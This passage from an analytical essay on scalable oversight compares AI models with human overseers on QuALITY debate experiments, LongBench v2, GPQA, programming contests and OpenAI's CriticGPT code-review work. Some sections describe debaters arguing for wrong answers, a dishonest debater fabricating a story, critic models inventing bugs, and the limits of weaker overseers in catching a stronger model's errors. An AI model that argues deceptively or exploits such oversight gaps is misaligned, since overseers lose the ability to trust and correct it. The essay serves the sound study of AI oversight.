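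Khan and colleagues say they hid the story because debates with nothing hidden had shown no benefit with the models available. A judge who has the same information as the debaters can ignore them and work out the answer alone. Another advantage of QuALITY was that models would argue for its wrong answers. On exam questions they often conceded or pointed out their own errors, but a long story usually contains something to quote in favour of either side.

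The 21 human judges answered 47 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge. The unaided human score comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

| Judge | Unaided, without the story | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The model judge scored 44.5 points lower when it could not see the story, and debate recovered about three fifths of that loss. Human judges gained a similar amount from debate and did better than the model judge in every setup. When several people judged the same debate question and the researchers weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%.

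In tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the debater defending the truth gained more from the extra skill, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This fits the results for human debaters in the earlier experiment and is encouraging for debate, because models were certain to become more persuasive.

In an earlier trial with GPT-4, Khan and colleagues did not select among 16 attempts per argument, and human judges still did better with debate than with consultancy. Selection therefore does not seem to be the whole reason they found a difference where Michael and colleagues had not. The two studies also differed in their prompts, judges and stopping rules. In Michael and colleagues' New York experiment, a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict had stopped after one round, before either side could reply,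 while Khan's judges always got three rounds. Khan and colleagues also used model judges to test the effects of the judge and the number of rounds separately. Stronger models judged the same debates more accurately, but rounds beyond the second did not help. This makes the stopping rule a less likely explanation, though people may respond to longer debates differently from models.

The quotations matter a great deal. The model judge's accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was true. Many real cases of oversight have no text that both sides accept as authoritative.

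These experiments also provide very little evidence about whether AI had overtaken people in ability. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, so the two were equally capable and differed only in access to the story. In the New York debates, debaters and judges came from the same group of people. The experiments show that a judge can often recover a fact from two biased informants who know it, but they don't show whether she could follow an argument that would be too difficult for her even if she had the story.

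### Models with the whole story

The table shows how models and people did on the four-choice version of QuALITY when both had the text. For the entries with retrieval, a program selected relevant material from the story for the model. The human figures are based on the majority vote of three readers.

| Who answered | Date | All questions | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best early model, with extracts | December 2021 | 55.4% | 46.1% |
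| GPT-4 with retrieval | June 2023 | 82.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, long-text version | January 2024 | 74.7% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, one sample question | March 2024 | 90.5% | not reported |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | September 2024 | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| Human readers | December 2021 | 93.5% | 89.1% |

The Claude score comes from Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), and the others come from the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus scored 89.2% without a sample question. The older Claude 2.0 scored 84.3% with a sample question and 80.5% without one.

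Measured against human accuracy of 93.5%, the real capability gap was −38 points in December 2021 and −27 for the assistant in Anthropic's 2022 experiment. It had shrunk to −11 by June 2023 and to −3 by March 2024. So when Michael and colleagues were running their debates, a judge who was allowed to read the story would still have understood it better than the models did. By the time Khan's results appeared, it was almost unnecessary to hide the story to keep the judge from outperforming the models, though a model that reads about as well as its overseer is still a weak test of overseeing a more capable one.

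No score on the leaderboard, including those in the table, exceeds 93.5%. But the leaderboard was last updated in September 2024 and includes no reasoning models, so it can't show whether the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026 have passed that score.

The 92.5% that Khan's model judge scored with the story looks like the nearest miss, but it comes from a different test. Khan and colleagues offered two answers instead of four, which makes guessing twice as successful. The effect is easy to estimate if a reader knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random. People's 89.1% on the hard subset then corresponds to knowing 85.5% of the answers:

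four choices: 85.5 + 14.5 / 4 = 89.1

two choices: 85.5 + 14.5 / 2 = 92.7

On that assumption, human readers would have scored 92.7% with two choices, almost exactly the same as GPT-4-Turbo. But the assumption is rough, and the questions also differed. The remaining wrong answer was the most tempting of the three, which makes the choice harder than if it had been picked at random. But the researchers kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, which favours people. Khan and colleagues expected people to score above 89% on this selection but didn't test them, so we can't tell from these figures whether people or GPT-4-Turbo read better.

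By coincidence, Michael and colleagues also give a figure of 92.5%, but theirs is an estimate of the highest accuracy a judge could reach given that some answer keys are doubtful, not a result that any model achieved. They based the estimate on how often debaters who had read the story thought the official answer was arguable or wrong.

The human score of 93.5% is a majority vote of three people, and a single reader would do worse. If each reader is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which equals 0.935 when p is about 0.845. In practice, readers tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting probably helped less than this, and a typical reader would score somewhere between 85% and 93%. Claude 3 Opus scored 90.5%, within that range. By March 2024 a model may well have read these stories as accurately as one ordinary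 careful person, though less accurately than three people voting together.

A score of 100% is not a realistic target either. Readers' votes largely determined the answer key, so a score partly measures agreement with other readers. *L-Eval* found annotation errors in the questions it borrowed and corrected or deleted them, so this key, like MMLU's, contains errors.

### LongBench v2: a crossing that depends on the clock

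On questions about longer documents, models passed the published human score in 2024. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 four-choice questions about novels, legal documents, financial reports, computer code and other long material. Half of the texts are longer than about 54,000 words, and the longest have two million. Human experts scored 53.7%. GPT-4o scored 50.1% when it answered directly, but the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%.

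The experts could give up after 15 minutes and answer "I don't know". At 250 words a minute, a 54,000-word text takes more than three and a half hours to read, so a person can read about 7% of it in 15 minutes. The experts could also search the files for keywords, much as the time-limited readers of QuALITY did. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that some questions could take several hours of reading, but they chose the limit because reviewing them properly would have been too expensive.

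The "experts" were 24 people chosen by field and year of study from a pool of students and graduates of leading universities. The question writers were told to avoid questions that needed much outside knowledge, so subject expertise probably helped less than having time to read. The reviewers didn't always use the time they had. Their median time was between 5 and 13 minutes in every category of document, and they earned a flat 25 yuan per question reviewed. They scored 22% on questions about several academic papers at once, slightly worse than guessing.

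The way the researchers selected questions lowered the human score further. They sent a question back to its writer to be made harder if a reviewer answered it correctly within three minutes. They also sent it back if three smaller models all got it right, but those models were much weaker than o1-preview. Reviewers answered "I don't know" in 8% of cases, and these counted as failures. Random guesses on those would have added about two points, half of o1-preview's lead.

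The reviewers scored 100% on the easy questions because that group contains only questions they had answered correctly within ten minutes. On the remaining 311 questions they scored 25.1%, the same as guessing, while o1-preview scored 52.1%. The model's overall lead therefore comes entirely from questions that the reviewers mostly failed to answer correctly in the time they had.

Later models have extended the lead slightly. The best score on the *LongBench v2* leaderboard is 63.3%, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025. The best model with downloadable weights, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, reached 60.6%. The leaderboard has no entries after July 2025, so it doesn't show how well the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

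For an overseer who really has only 15 minutes, this is a meaningful result. On average, such a person would have done better to accept Gemini's answer than to search the document alone. Whether the model reads better than a person is another matter, because the score needed to decide it is missing. If x stands for what the same experts would score with adequate time, Gemini's lead divides as follows:

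observed gap = (model − untimed experts) + (untimed experts − timed experts)

9.6 = (63.3 − x) + (x − 53.7)

The real capability gap is positive only if x is below 63.3%, which seems unlikely. The question writers had read or used the documents themselves, and the researchers checked 70 of the questions against the evidence and judged 68 completely correct. On QuALITY, people scored about 49% with five minutes and 93.5% with unlimited time, although that compares individuals with a vote of three. The documents here are roughly ten times as long, and a tired reader forgets things that a model may not, so x could be well below 90% with people still ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

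## Graduate-level science questions: GPT-4 passes non-experts, o1 passes experts

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of questions that usually take years of training to answer, so an experimenter can use it to find outmatched overseers without hiding anything from them. Someone who has never studied organic chemistry can't catch up in half an hour, even with the whole web to search, whereas an overseer who hasn't read a story can catch up by reading it.

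David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA in November 2023. Several had worked on earlier oversight experiments or their materials, including Richard Yuanzhe Pang on QuALITY, Julian Michael on the New York debates, and Samuel Bowman on Anthropic's sandwiching experiment.

### Why nothing had to be hidden

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-choice questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. Two other specialists in the same field and three skilled non-experts from other fields then attempted each question. The specialists got 65% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), while the non-experts got 34% with unrestricted web access.

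In a blog post on NYU's website, a GPQA co-author writes that the non-experts spent over 35 minutes on the average question, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. MMLU's crowdworkers may have scored low because they were careless, but that is a much less likely explanation for the GPQA non-experts' low score. The project cost about $120,000, and experts earned nearly $100 an hour.

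If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 34% means they knew 12% of the answers, and 65% means they knew 53%. Both scores come from people who attempted the questions, whereas MMLU's expert score was an estimate.

A physics question that Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page from the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, gives as an example shows what the non-experts lacked. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the question is which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A short-lived state has a slightly blurred energy, and the width of the blur is roughly

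ħ / lifetime = (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶) / 10⁻⁹ = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts

for the shorter-lived state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Only 10⁻⁴ is larger than that. The arithmetic takes a minute, but a person has to know that lifetime and energy are related in this way, or at least know what to search for.

### GPT-4 and the non-experts

*Sanity Checks* reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out, 5 points above the non-experts and 26 below the specialists. Its ability therefore fell between the two groups, as a sandwiching experiment requires. The non-experts had the full question, the web and plenty of time, so GPT-4's whole lead over them counts as a real capability gap.

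The lead is small, however, and the two scores cover different questions. *Sanity Checks* gives GPT-4's 39% for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, while the non-experts' 34% is for the larger collection. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page of independent test results, the subset includes only questions that at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly, so their average on it can't be higher than 33.3%, whatever their ability. GPT-4's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the late-2023 result is only moderate evidence that it had overtaken non-experts.

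GPT-4o, released in May 2024, beat the non-experts much more clearly. It scored 50.3% in Vals AI's test, 17 points above the highest average the non-experts could have had on Diamond.

Even so, neither model was accurate enough to be much use as an authority. GPT-4 got 61% of the questions wrong, and GPT-4o got about half wrong. When a model outperforms its overseers but is still often wrong, they need a way to tell which of its answers to accept.

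### o1 and the PhD-level experts

In September 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and reported that o1 was the first model to score higher than they did. Human Progress reproduces part of a *Nature* news report that puts the experts' score at just under 70%. Inspect Evals gives a human expert score of 69.7%, although it credits the figure to the GPQA paper, not OpenAI. A score of 69.7% matches 138 correct answers out of 198, so OpenAI may have collected one expert answer per question.

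OpenAI's scores for its models, with one attempt per question, were as follows. The last row is an inference from the scores.

| Model | All questions | Physics | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 59.5% | 61.6% | 40.2% |
| o1-preview | 73.3% | 89.4% | 65.9% | 59.9% |
| o1 | 77.3% | 92.8% | 69.2% | 64.7% |
| Number of questions | 198 | about 86 | about 19 | about 93 |

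Each overall score is an average of the three subject scores, weighted by the number of questions in each subject, and these question counts are the ones that fit. OpenAI's majority-vote results over 64 attempts also match these counts. In biology, for example, the three models scored 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4%, which are 12, 14 and 13 correct answers out of 19.

Physics accounts for all of o1's lead. Suppose the experts scored 69.7% in every subject. The lead of 7.6 points then breaks down like this:

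physics: (86 / 198) × (92.8 − 69.7) = +10.0

biology: (19 / 198) × (69.2 − 69.7) = −0.05

chemistry: (93 / 198) × (64.7 − 69.7) = −2.3

On this assumption, o1 was far better than physicists, about equal to biologists and somewhat worse than chemists. But the assumption may well be wrong, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the experts' scores by subject. Chemistry was also GPT-4o's worst subject, so the chemistry questions may be harder for everyone. If the chemists scored 60%, the physicists and biologists must have averaged 78%, and o1 outscored the chemists.

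"Passed experts" therefore means that o1 beat a composite of a physicist, a biologist and a chemist, each answering questions in their own subject. No real overseer has all three kinds of expertise. In September 2024, a chemist may still have been better than o1 at chemistry, but would have been a non-expert when checking its physics answers, 93% of which were right. The biology result is weak evidence either way, because 19 questions give a standard error of more than 10 points.

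From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. The physics questions may have suited o1 because many involve long calculations, and OpenAI had trained it to work through problems at length. OpenAI also asked people to compare how o1-preview and GPT-4o answered more open-ended requests. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

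### How secure was the lead?

A test of 198 questions is short enough for luck to matter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible ones, and publishing the number of questions and the standard error with each score. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). For o1 and the experts, this gives

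o1: √(0.773 × 0.227 / 198) = 0.0298

experts: √(0.697 × 0.303 / 198) = 0.0327

difference: √(0.0298² + 0.0327²) = 0.0442

o1's lead of 7.6 points is thus about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two. If o1 and the experts were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. o1-preview's lead of 3.6 points is only 0.8 standard errors.

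This calculation treats the experts' and o1's results as independent, although both answered the same questions. If the questions that were hard for the experts also tended to be hard for o1, some of the chance variation in their scores cancels out when they are compared. A correlation of about 0.26 between their results would raise the lead to two standard errors.

But the experts' answers may not have been independent. One careless physicist who answered 30 questions would have lowered the average on all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows that accounting for related groups of questions can more than triple the standard error, and the same reasoning applies to groups of answers from one person. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many experts took part, so nobody can make this correction from the published figures.

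The score for o1 also varied between testers. Vals AI measured 73.2%, 4 points lower than OpenAI, which had used the maximum amount of computation per answer. With the Vals AI score, o1's lead over the experts shrinks to 3.5 points.

### Which expert score?

People often compare models' Diamond scores with an expert score from a broader set of questions. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* describes Diamond as 198 questions on which PhD-level experts score 65%. In the NYU post, GPQA's co-author explains that the 65% covers every question the writers submitted, before filtering. The experts later admitted they were wrong in a quarter of the cases where they had disagreed with the question's writer. If those cases count as agreement, the figure rises to 74%.

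For Diamond itself, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses an expert score of 81.2%. By that standard, o1 never passed the experts, and OpenAI's o3 was the first model to do so, scoring 87.7% in late 2024.

| Expert score | Who answered | Questions | o1's 77.3% compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's specialists | All submitted questions | +12.3 |
| 74% | The same, with admitted mistakes counted as agreement | All submitted questions | +3.3 |
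| 69.7% | OpenAI's recruits | Diamond | +7.6 |
| 81.2% | GPQA's specialists | Diamond | −3.9 |

The two Diamond scores differ by more than 11 points, probably in large part because of how the researchers chose the questions. They put a question in Diamond only if both specialists had answered it correctly, or if one had and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. The specialists' average therefore could not have been lower than 50%. If the 81.2% gives both specialists equal weight, about 38% of the questions got in despite one specialist's wrong answer, since 100 − 38 / 2 = 81.

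Choosing questions this way raises the scores of the people whose answers were used to choose them. If all questions were equally hard and every specialist had a 65% chance of answering each one correctly, keeping only the questions that two specialists both got right would give those two a score of 100%. A new specialist would still score 65% on the same questions, because the first two had only been lucky on them. Real questions differ in difficulty, so some of the improvement carries over to new people, but not all of it.

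Diamond's other rule, that most non-experts must have answered a question wrong, probably makes the set harder by removing questions that are easy for everybody. A new group of experts might therefore find Diamond only slightly easier than the full GPQA set. The experts OpenAI recruited did score slightly higher on Diamond than GPQA's own experts had on the full set.

OpenAI's figure avoids this bias because its recruits had no part in choosing the questions. The figure may have a different bias, because OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how long the recruits had, what they could look up or whether they were paid for correct answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires developers to state at least the time and resources that human participants had. It warns that a poorly motivated or equipped group can score too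 low and make a model look more dangerous than it is.

A well-prepared group of new experts would probably score between 69.7% and 81.2%. o1's 77.3% is within that range, so it is safest to say that o1 matched experts in September 2024 and may have passed them. Chance and the choice of expert score make it uncertain whether o1 passed experts, but there is much less doubt about the models that followed.

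### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

The table compares later models with both expert scores for Diamond. The standard errors use the same method as before.

| Model | Date | Score | Lead over 69.7% | In standard errors | Lead over 81.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 | 77.3% | 7.6 | 1.7 | −3.9 |
| o3 | Late 2024 | 87.7% | 18.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 92.9% | 23.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
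| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96.3% | 26.6 | 7.5 | 15.1 |

Within months of reporting o1's score, OpenAI reported a score for o3 that was clearly above that of its own experts. Vals AI measured a lower score for o3, 84.1%, which is still higher than both expert scores. By the end of 2025, when Inspect Evals tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best models scored more than 10 points above even the inflated expert score of 81.2%.

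Developers' own scores on this test seem generally trustworthy. Epoch AI, a research group, ran Diamond on the best models of eight developers and found no significant difference from the published scores. GPT-5 scored 84.5% in Epoch's run and 85.7% in OpenAI's, while Grok 4 scored 87.0% in Epoch's run and 87.5% in xAI's.

A model's score still depends heavily on how it is run. GPT-5.1, released more than a year after o1, scored 86.6% in Vals AI's test but only 65.2% in Inspect Evals', below OpenAI's experts. This is most likely because the model did far less reasoning in Inspect Evals' run, which finished all 198 questions in about two minutes, while Vals AI recorded 86 seconds per question. A reasoning model whose published score beats experts may therefore not outperform them when people use it on a quick setting.

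Vals AI has since stopped running Diamond on new models because so many score near the top. The best result in its archive is 95.5%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of less than two questions.

### Flawed questions and the highest possible score

A GPQA co-author expected up to about a third of the submitted questions to contain mistakes, because specialists had disagreed with the question writers on 35% of them. Excluding disagreements where the specialists admitted their own mistakes lowers the estimate to at most 26%. Diamond should contain far fewer mistakes, because at least one specialist had confirmed each answer. But a specialist can pick the expected option for the wrong reason, so the co-author would say only that 74% to 100% of Diamond's questions are sound, and guessed that the figure was near the top of that range.

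People can sometimes still find the expected answer to a flawed question. One GPQA question is about Kraus operators, which describe how a process such as noise changes a quantum state. The question wrongly refers to the operators of a state, and the co-author says it also contains an error in a formula. One specialist agreed with the expected answer and thought the question was good, while another pointed out the wording error. A physicist who later wrote to the co-author could tell which option was meant from general conditions that Kraus operators must satisfy.

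If a share f of the questions is flawed, and a model matches the answer key on a share g of those, the highest score it can reach is

highest score = (1 − f) + f × g

For the full collection, with f at 26% and g at the guessing rate of 25%, this is 80.5%. The same formula limits how many questions in Diamond can be flawed. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, so if it could only guess on the flawed questions, they make up at most 5% of Diamond, or about 10 questions. If it matched the answer key on half of the flawed questions, the limit is about 15.

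A model can exceed the limit if it is very good at matching wrong answers in the key. GPQA's co-author argues that, above a certain score, a model improves mainly by predicting the mistakes that question writers tend to make. Memorising the answer key could also help, as with MMLU. Both effects make the last few points hard to interpret, but they matter little for o1, which scored well below any plausible limit for Diamond. Flawed questions would also have lowered the scores of OpenAI's experts on the same test, so they are unlikely to explain o1's lead.

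*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for suspicious questions by comparing the answers of weaker and stronger models. On 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to agree on an option that the key marks as wrong. If the key were wrong on all six, and on the same proportion of the other Diamond questions, a scientist who answered every question correctly would score 96.4%, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score.

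That match may be a coincidence. The paper treats Diamond's answers as correct because non-experts can't reliably settle such disputes, and it notes that the question writers designed their wrong options to be tempting. On one of the six questions, many strong models would analyse all the structural forms of a molecule but prioritise those most likely to be biologically active. A specialist in drug research would have to judge whether this is a mistake or a reasonable professional judgement.

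### Answering questions and checking answers

OpenAI cautioned that o1 was not more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. The published comparison also covers only how accurately o1 and the experts each answered the questions, so it doesn't show how well the experts could have judged o1's answers.

GPQA's history suggests that specialists can recognise some answers they failed to find. Their answers to 35% of the submitted questions were marked wrong, and in a quarter of those cases they said they had made a mistake or described it. One wrote of the Kraus operator question, "I made a careless mistake, indeed." This is encouraging for oversight, but the evidence is weak because the specialists were reacting to answers that the question writers believed to be correct. Researchers have since used GPQA to test how well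 weaker models judge both right and wrong answers.

Comparing a model's answers with their own is a poor way for experts to find its mistakes unless they can also judge its reasoning well. o1 got about 45 of the 198 questions wrong. Suppose an expert answers every question alone, with the 69.7% accuracy of the experts OpenAI recruited, and flags each one where o1 gives a different answer. If the expert's mistakes are unrelated to o1's and both are spread evenly over the wrong options, the expert will flag about 40 of o1's 45 mistakes but also about 46 of its correct answers, so more than half of the flags will be false alarms.

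With GPT-6 Astra, the same method almost entirely fails. About 7 of the model's answers are marked wrong, and some of those may be errors in the answer key. The expert would flag about 6 of them, along with 58 correct answers. To tell the two groups apart, the expert would have to follow the model's argument on each disputed question and find any faulty step, a skill that GPQA scores don't measure.

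## Code: models against the people who check programs

An overseer who doubts a model's program can run it and check the output. GPQA's experts could not check a chemistry answer this way. But a program can pass all its tests and still fail in use, so programmers also read each other's code before they adopt it. Writing and reviewing code are different skills, and models did not overtake people at both at the same time.

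### Writing programs

Contests offer the simplest comparison between models and human programmers. On the contest website Codeforces, people write short programs to solve puzzles, and automated tests check whether the programs work. In September 2024, OpenAI simulated these contests, allowed its models ten submissions, and calculated where they would have ranked among the human competitors. The last model in the table is a version of o1 with extra training in programming.

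| Model | Rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra training | 1,807 | 93rd |

The ratings follow the Elo system, familiar from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

o1's rating is 865 points higher than GPT-4o's, which gives it a 99% chance of winning. Even o1-preview would win about 93% of the time.

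GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was worse than almost nine in ten competitors. Four months later, o1-preview was better than most of them, so September 2024 is a reasonable date for when models passed the typical contest programmer. People who enter these contests tend to practise for them, so many working programmers would probably have lost to a model sooner. But contest problems are short and precisely stated, unlike most professional work.

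OpenAI also entered the specially trained version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, under the same rules as the human contestants. The model had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. It wrote many more programs than that, and OpenAI's system chose which to submit, partly by running them on tests the model had written. The model scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. If the system had picked the 50 programs for each problem at random, the model would have scored 156 on average.

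When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any selection. The model could evidently write programs good enough for a gold medal, but neither it nor the selection system could reliably identify them. With 10,000 submissions, the official tests identified them instead.

Models can now write much longer programs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from those times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a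 horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

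A long time horizon doesn't show that a model is better than people, so it can't establish when models overtook professionals at longer programming tasks. METR bases most of its task lengths on successful human attempts, and the horizon doesn't measure how often people fail at the same tasks. METR's human testers also start each task without background, much like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would probably do better.

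Models had made less progress on tasks that could not be marked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is some evidence that a model's skill at writing code need not carry over to evaluating other people's work.

### How OpenAI trained a model to find bugs

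By mid-2024, a model was already better than some paid reviewers at checking short programs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to review ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT receives a request and ChatGPT's answer, quotes passages from the answer, and explains what is wrong with each one.

One request was for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program worked out the file's full path and checked whether it began with "/safedir". CriticGPT identified a flaw in this check, which would also allow files in a folder with a similar name. For instance, the path of a file in /safedir_private also begins with "/safedir". A person who had overlooked the problem can confirm it by comparing the two folder names.

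To train CriticGPT, the researchers needed programs with known bugs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to explain each bug as if they had found it while reviewing somebody else's code. The researchers also gave the contractors an existing critic model and asked them to make sure it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

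The same contractor then compared four reviews of the altered program. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own explanation of the bug. OpenAI trained another model to predict the contractors' rankings, and used its predictions as the reward when training CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. For each program it reviewed, CriticGPT finally produced 28 candidate reviews, and a search procedure picked the one with the highest total:

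total = predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces longer reviews. At the setting behind the main results, CriticGPT criticised four passages per program on average.

Planting bugs reduced disagreement among the contractors, which is a problem for any attempt to train a model on human judgement. They often disagreed about which of two reviews of an ordinary ChatGPT answer was better, because none of them knew for certain what was wrong with the program. They agreed much more often when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics that OpenAI trained without planted bugs performed much worse, probably because the contractors' inconsistent rankings gave them a poor reward to learn from.

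### Paid reviewers against CriticGPT

For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT also wrote reviews. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

The contractors caught the fewest planted bugs. ChatGPT, given only a prompt to review the code, caught substantially more, and CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT, even without CriticGPT's final search. Contractors who compared the reviews without knowing who had written them preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

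The reviewers had the same program as the models and no short deadline, so neither of the usual handicaps explains the result. But the planted bugs may have suited CriticGPT, which was trained on thousands of similar ones. ChatGPT had no such training, and the contractors who planted the bugs tried to choose ones a critic model would miss. ChatGPT's lead over the human reviewers is therefore stronger evidence of a real capability gap than CriticGPT's larger lead.

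The researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had introduced on its own and which a contractor had already noticed. These were easier to find and less serious. The selection also favours people, because it leaves out every bug the original contractor missed. CriticGPT's reviews still won 62.8% of comparisons with human reviews, with a standard error of a little over 2 percentage points.

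McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the contractors' shortfall to three causes, in order of importance. The contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the Python library that a program used, and some of the planted bugs were hard to spot.

The order matters because the biggest reason has more to do with thoroughness than knowledge. Suppose each comment in a review has a 30% chance of naming the planted bug, whoever writes it. A reviewer who makes two comments will catch it 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time, and one who makes four will catch it 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real comments are not independent guesses, but the example shows how equally skilled reviewers could differ widely in how many bugs they catch. A developer could close that part of the gap by asking for longer reviews, while unfamiliarity with a library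 takes longer to fix.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that these contractors were not the best human reviewers available, and think it "surely possible" to find people who could outperform the models. They chose this group because it was representative of the people whose judgements went into ChatGPT's training. That makes it the right comparison for OpenAI's own purposes, but it doesn't measure how the models would have done against a senior engineer who specialised in the software under review.

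With that restriction, models passed experienced paid reviewers at finding bugs in short Python programs in mid-2024. In programming contests that year, GPT-4o still lost to almost nine in ten competitors. The two comparisons involve different people and tasks, but this order is surprising if one assumes that people will stay ahead longer at checking programs than at writing them.

### Invented bugs and human-model teams

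The models' reviews contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than human reviews did. CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as "still quite high". After its correct warning in the /safedir example, CriticGPT objected that the program could open files only for reading, although the request hadn't mentioned writing to them.

A review that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include something untrue. An invented bug could persuade a contractor to mark down a correct program. The search procedure lets a developer choose the balance between missed bugs and false alarms, but the researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

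Another way to reduce false alarms is to have a person check the critic's work. In a further test, contractors could edit CriticGPT's reviews. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often rewrote them or added new ones. The edited reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They were also more complete than reviews people wrote alone.

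In Anthropic's experiment two years earlier, people with an assistant had beaten both the assistant and people on their own, because the person and the assistant each had information the other lacked. In the CriticGPT experiment, the person mostly removed mistakes. In overall preference, the joint reviews won 60.4% of comparisons with purely human ones and CriticGPT's won 62.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

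The researchers then tried a critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor rechecked the answer with the critic's review. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a review, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic had selected which answers to send back, so the difference comes partly from that selection and partly from its explanations. Either way, it led people to errors that the original overseer had approved.

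All of these results concern how many bugs a reviewer mentions. The researchers also measured judging accuracy directly. They generated solutions to difficult contest problems until they had pairs in which one program passed the tests and the other didn't. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program and could not run either one. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the critic model's reviews of both programs gave them no significant help.

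The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation. ChatGPT could rarely solve these problems, so the researchers generated many attempts to get one working program, but the critic had only one attempt at reviewing each program. The reviewers also had a time limit and weren't allowed to run code, so the test doesn't show that they would have been helpless in normal conditions, only that a model can fail to help with the problems where people need it most.

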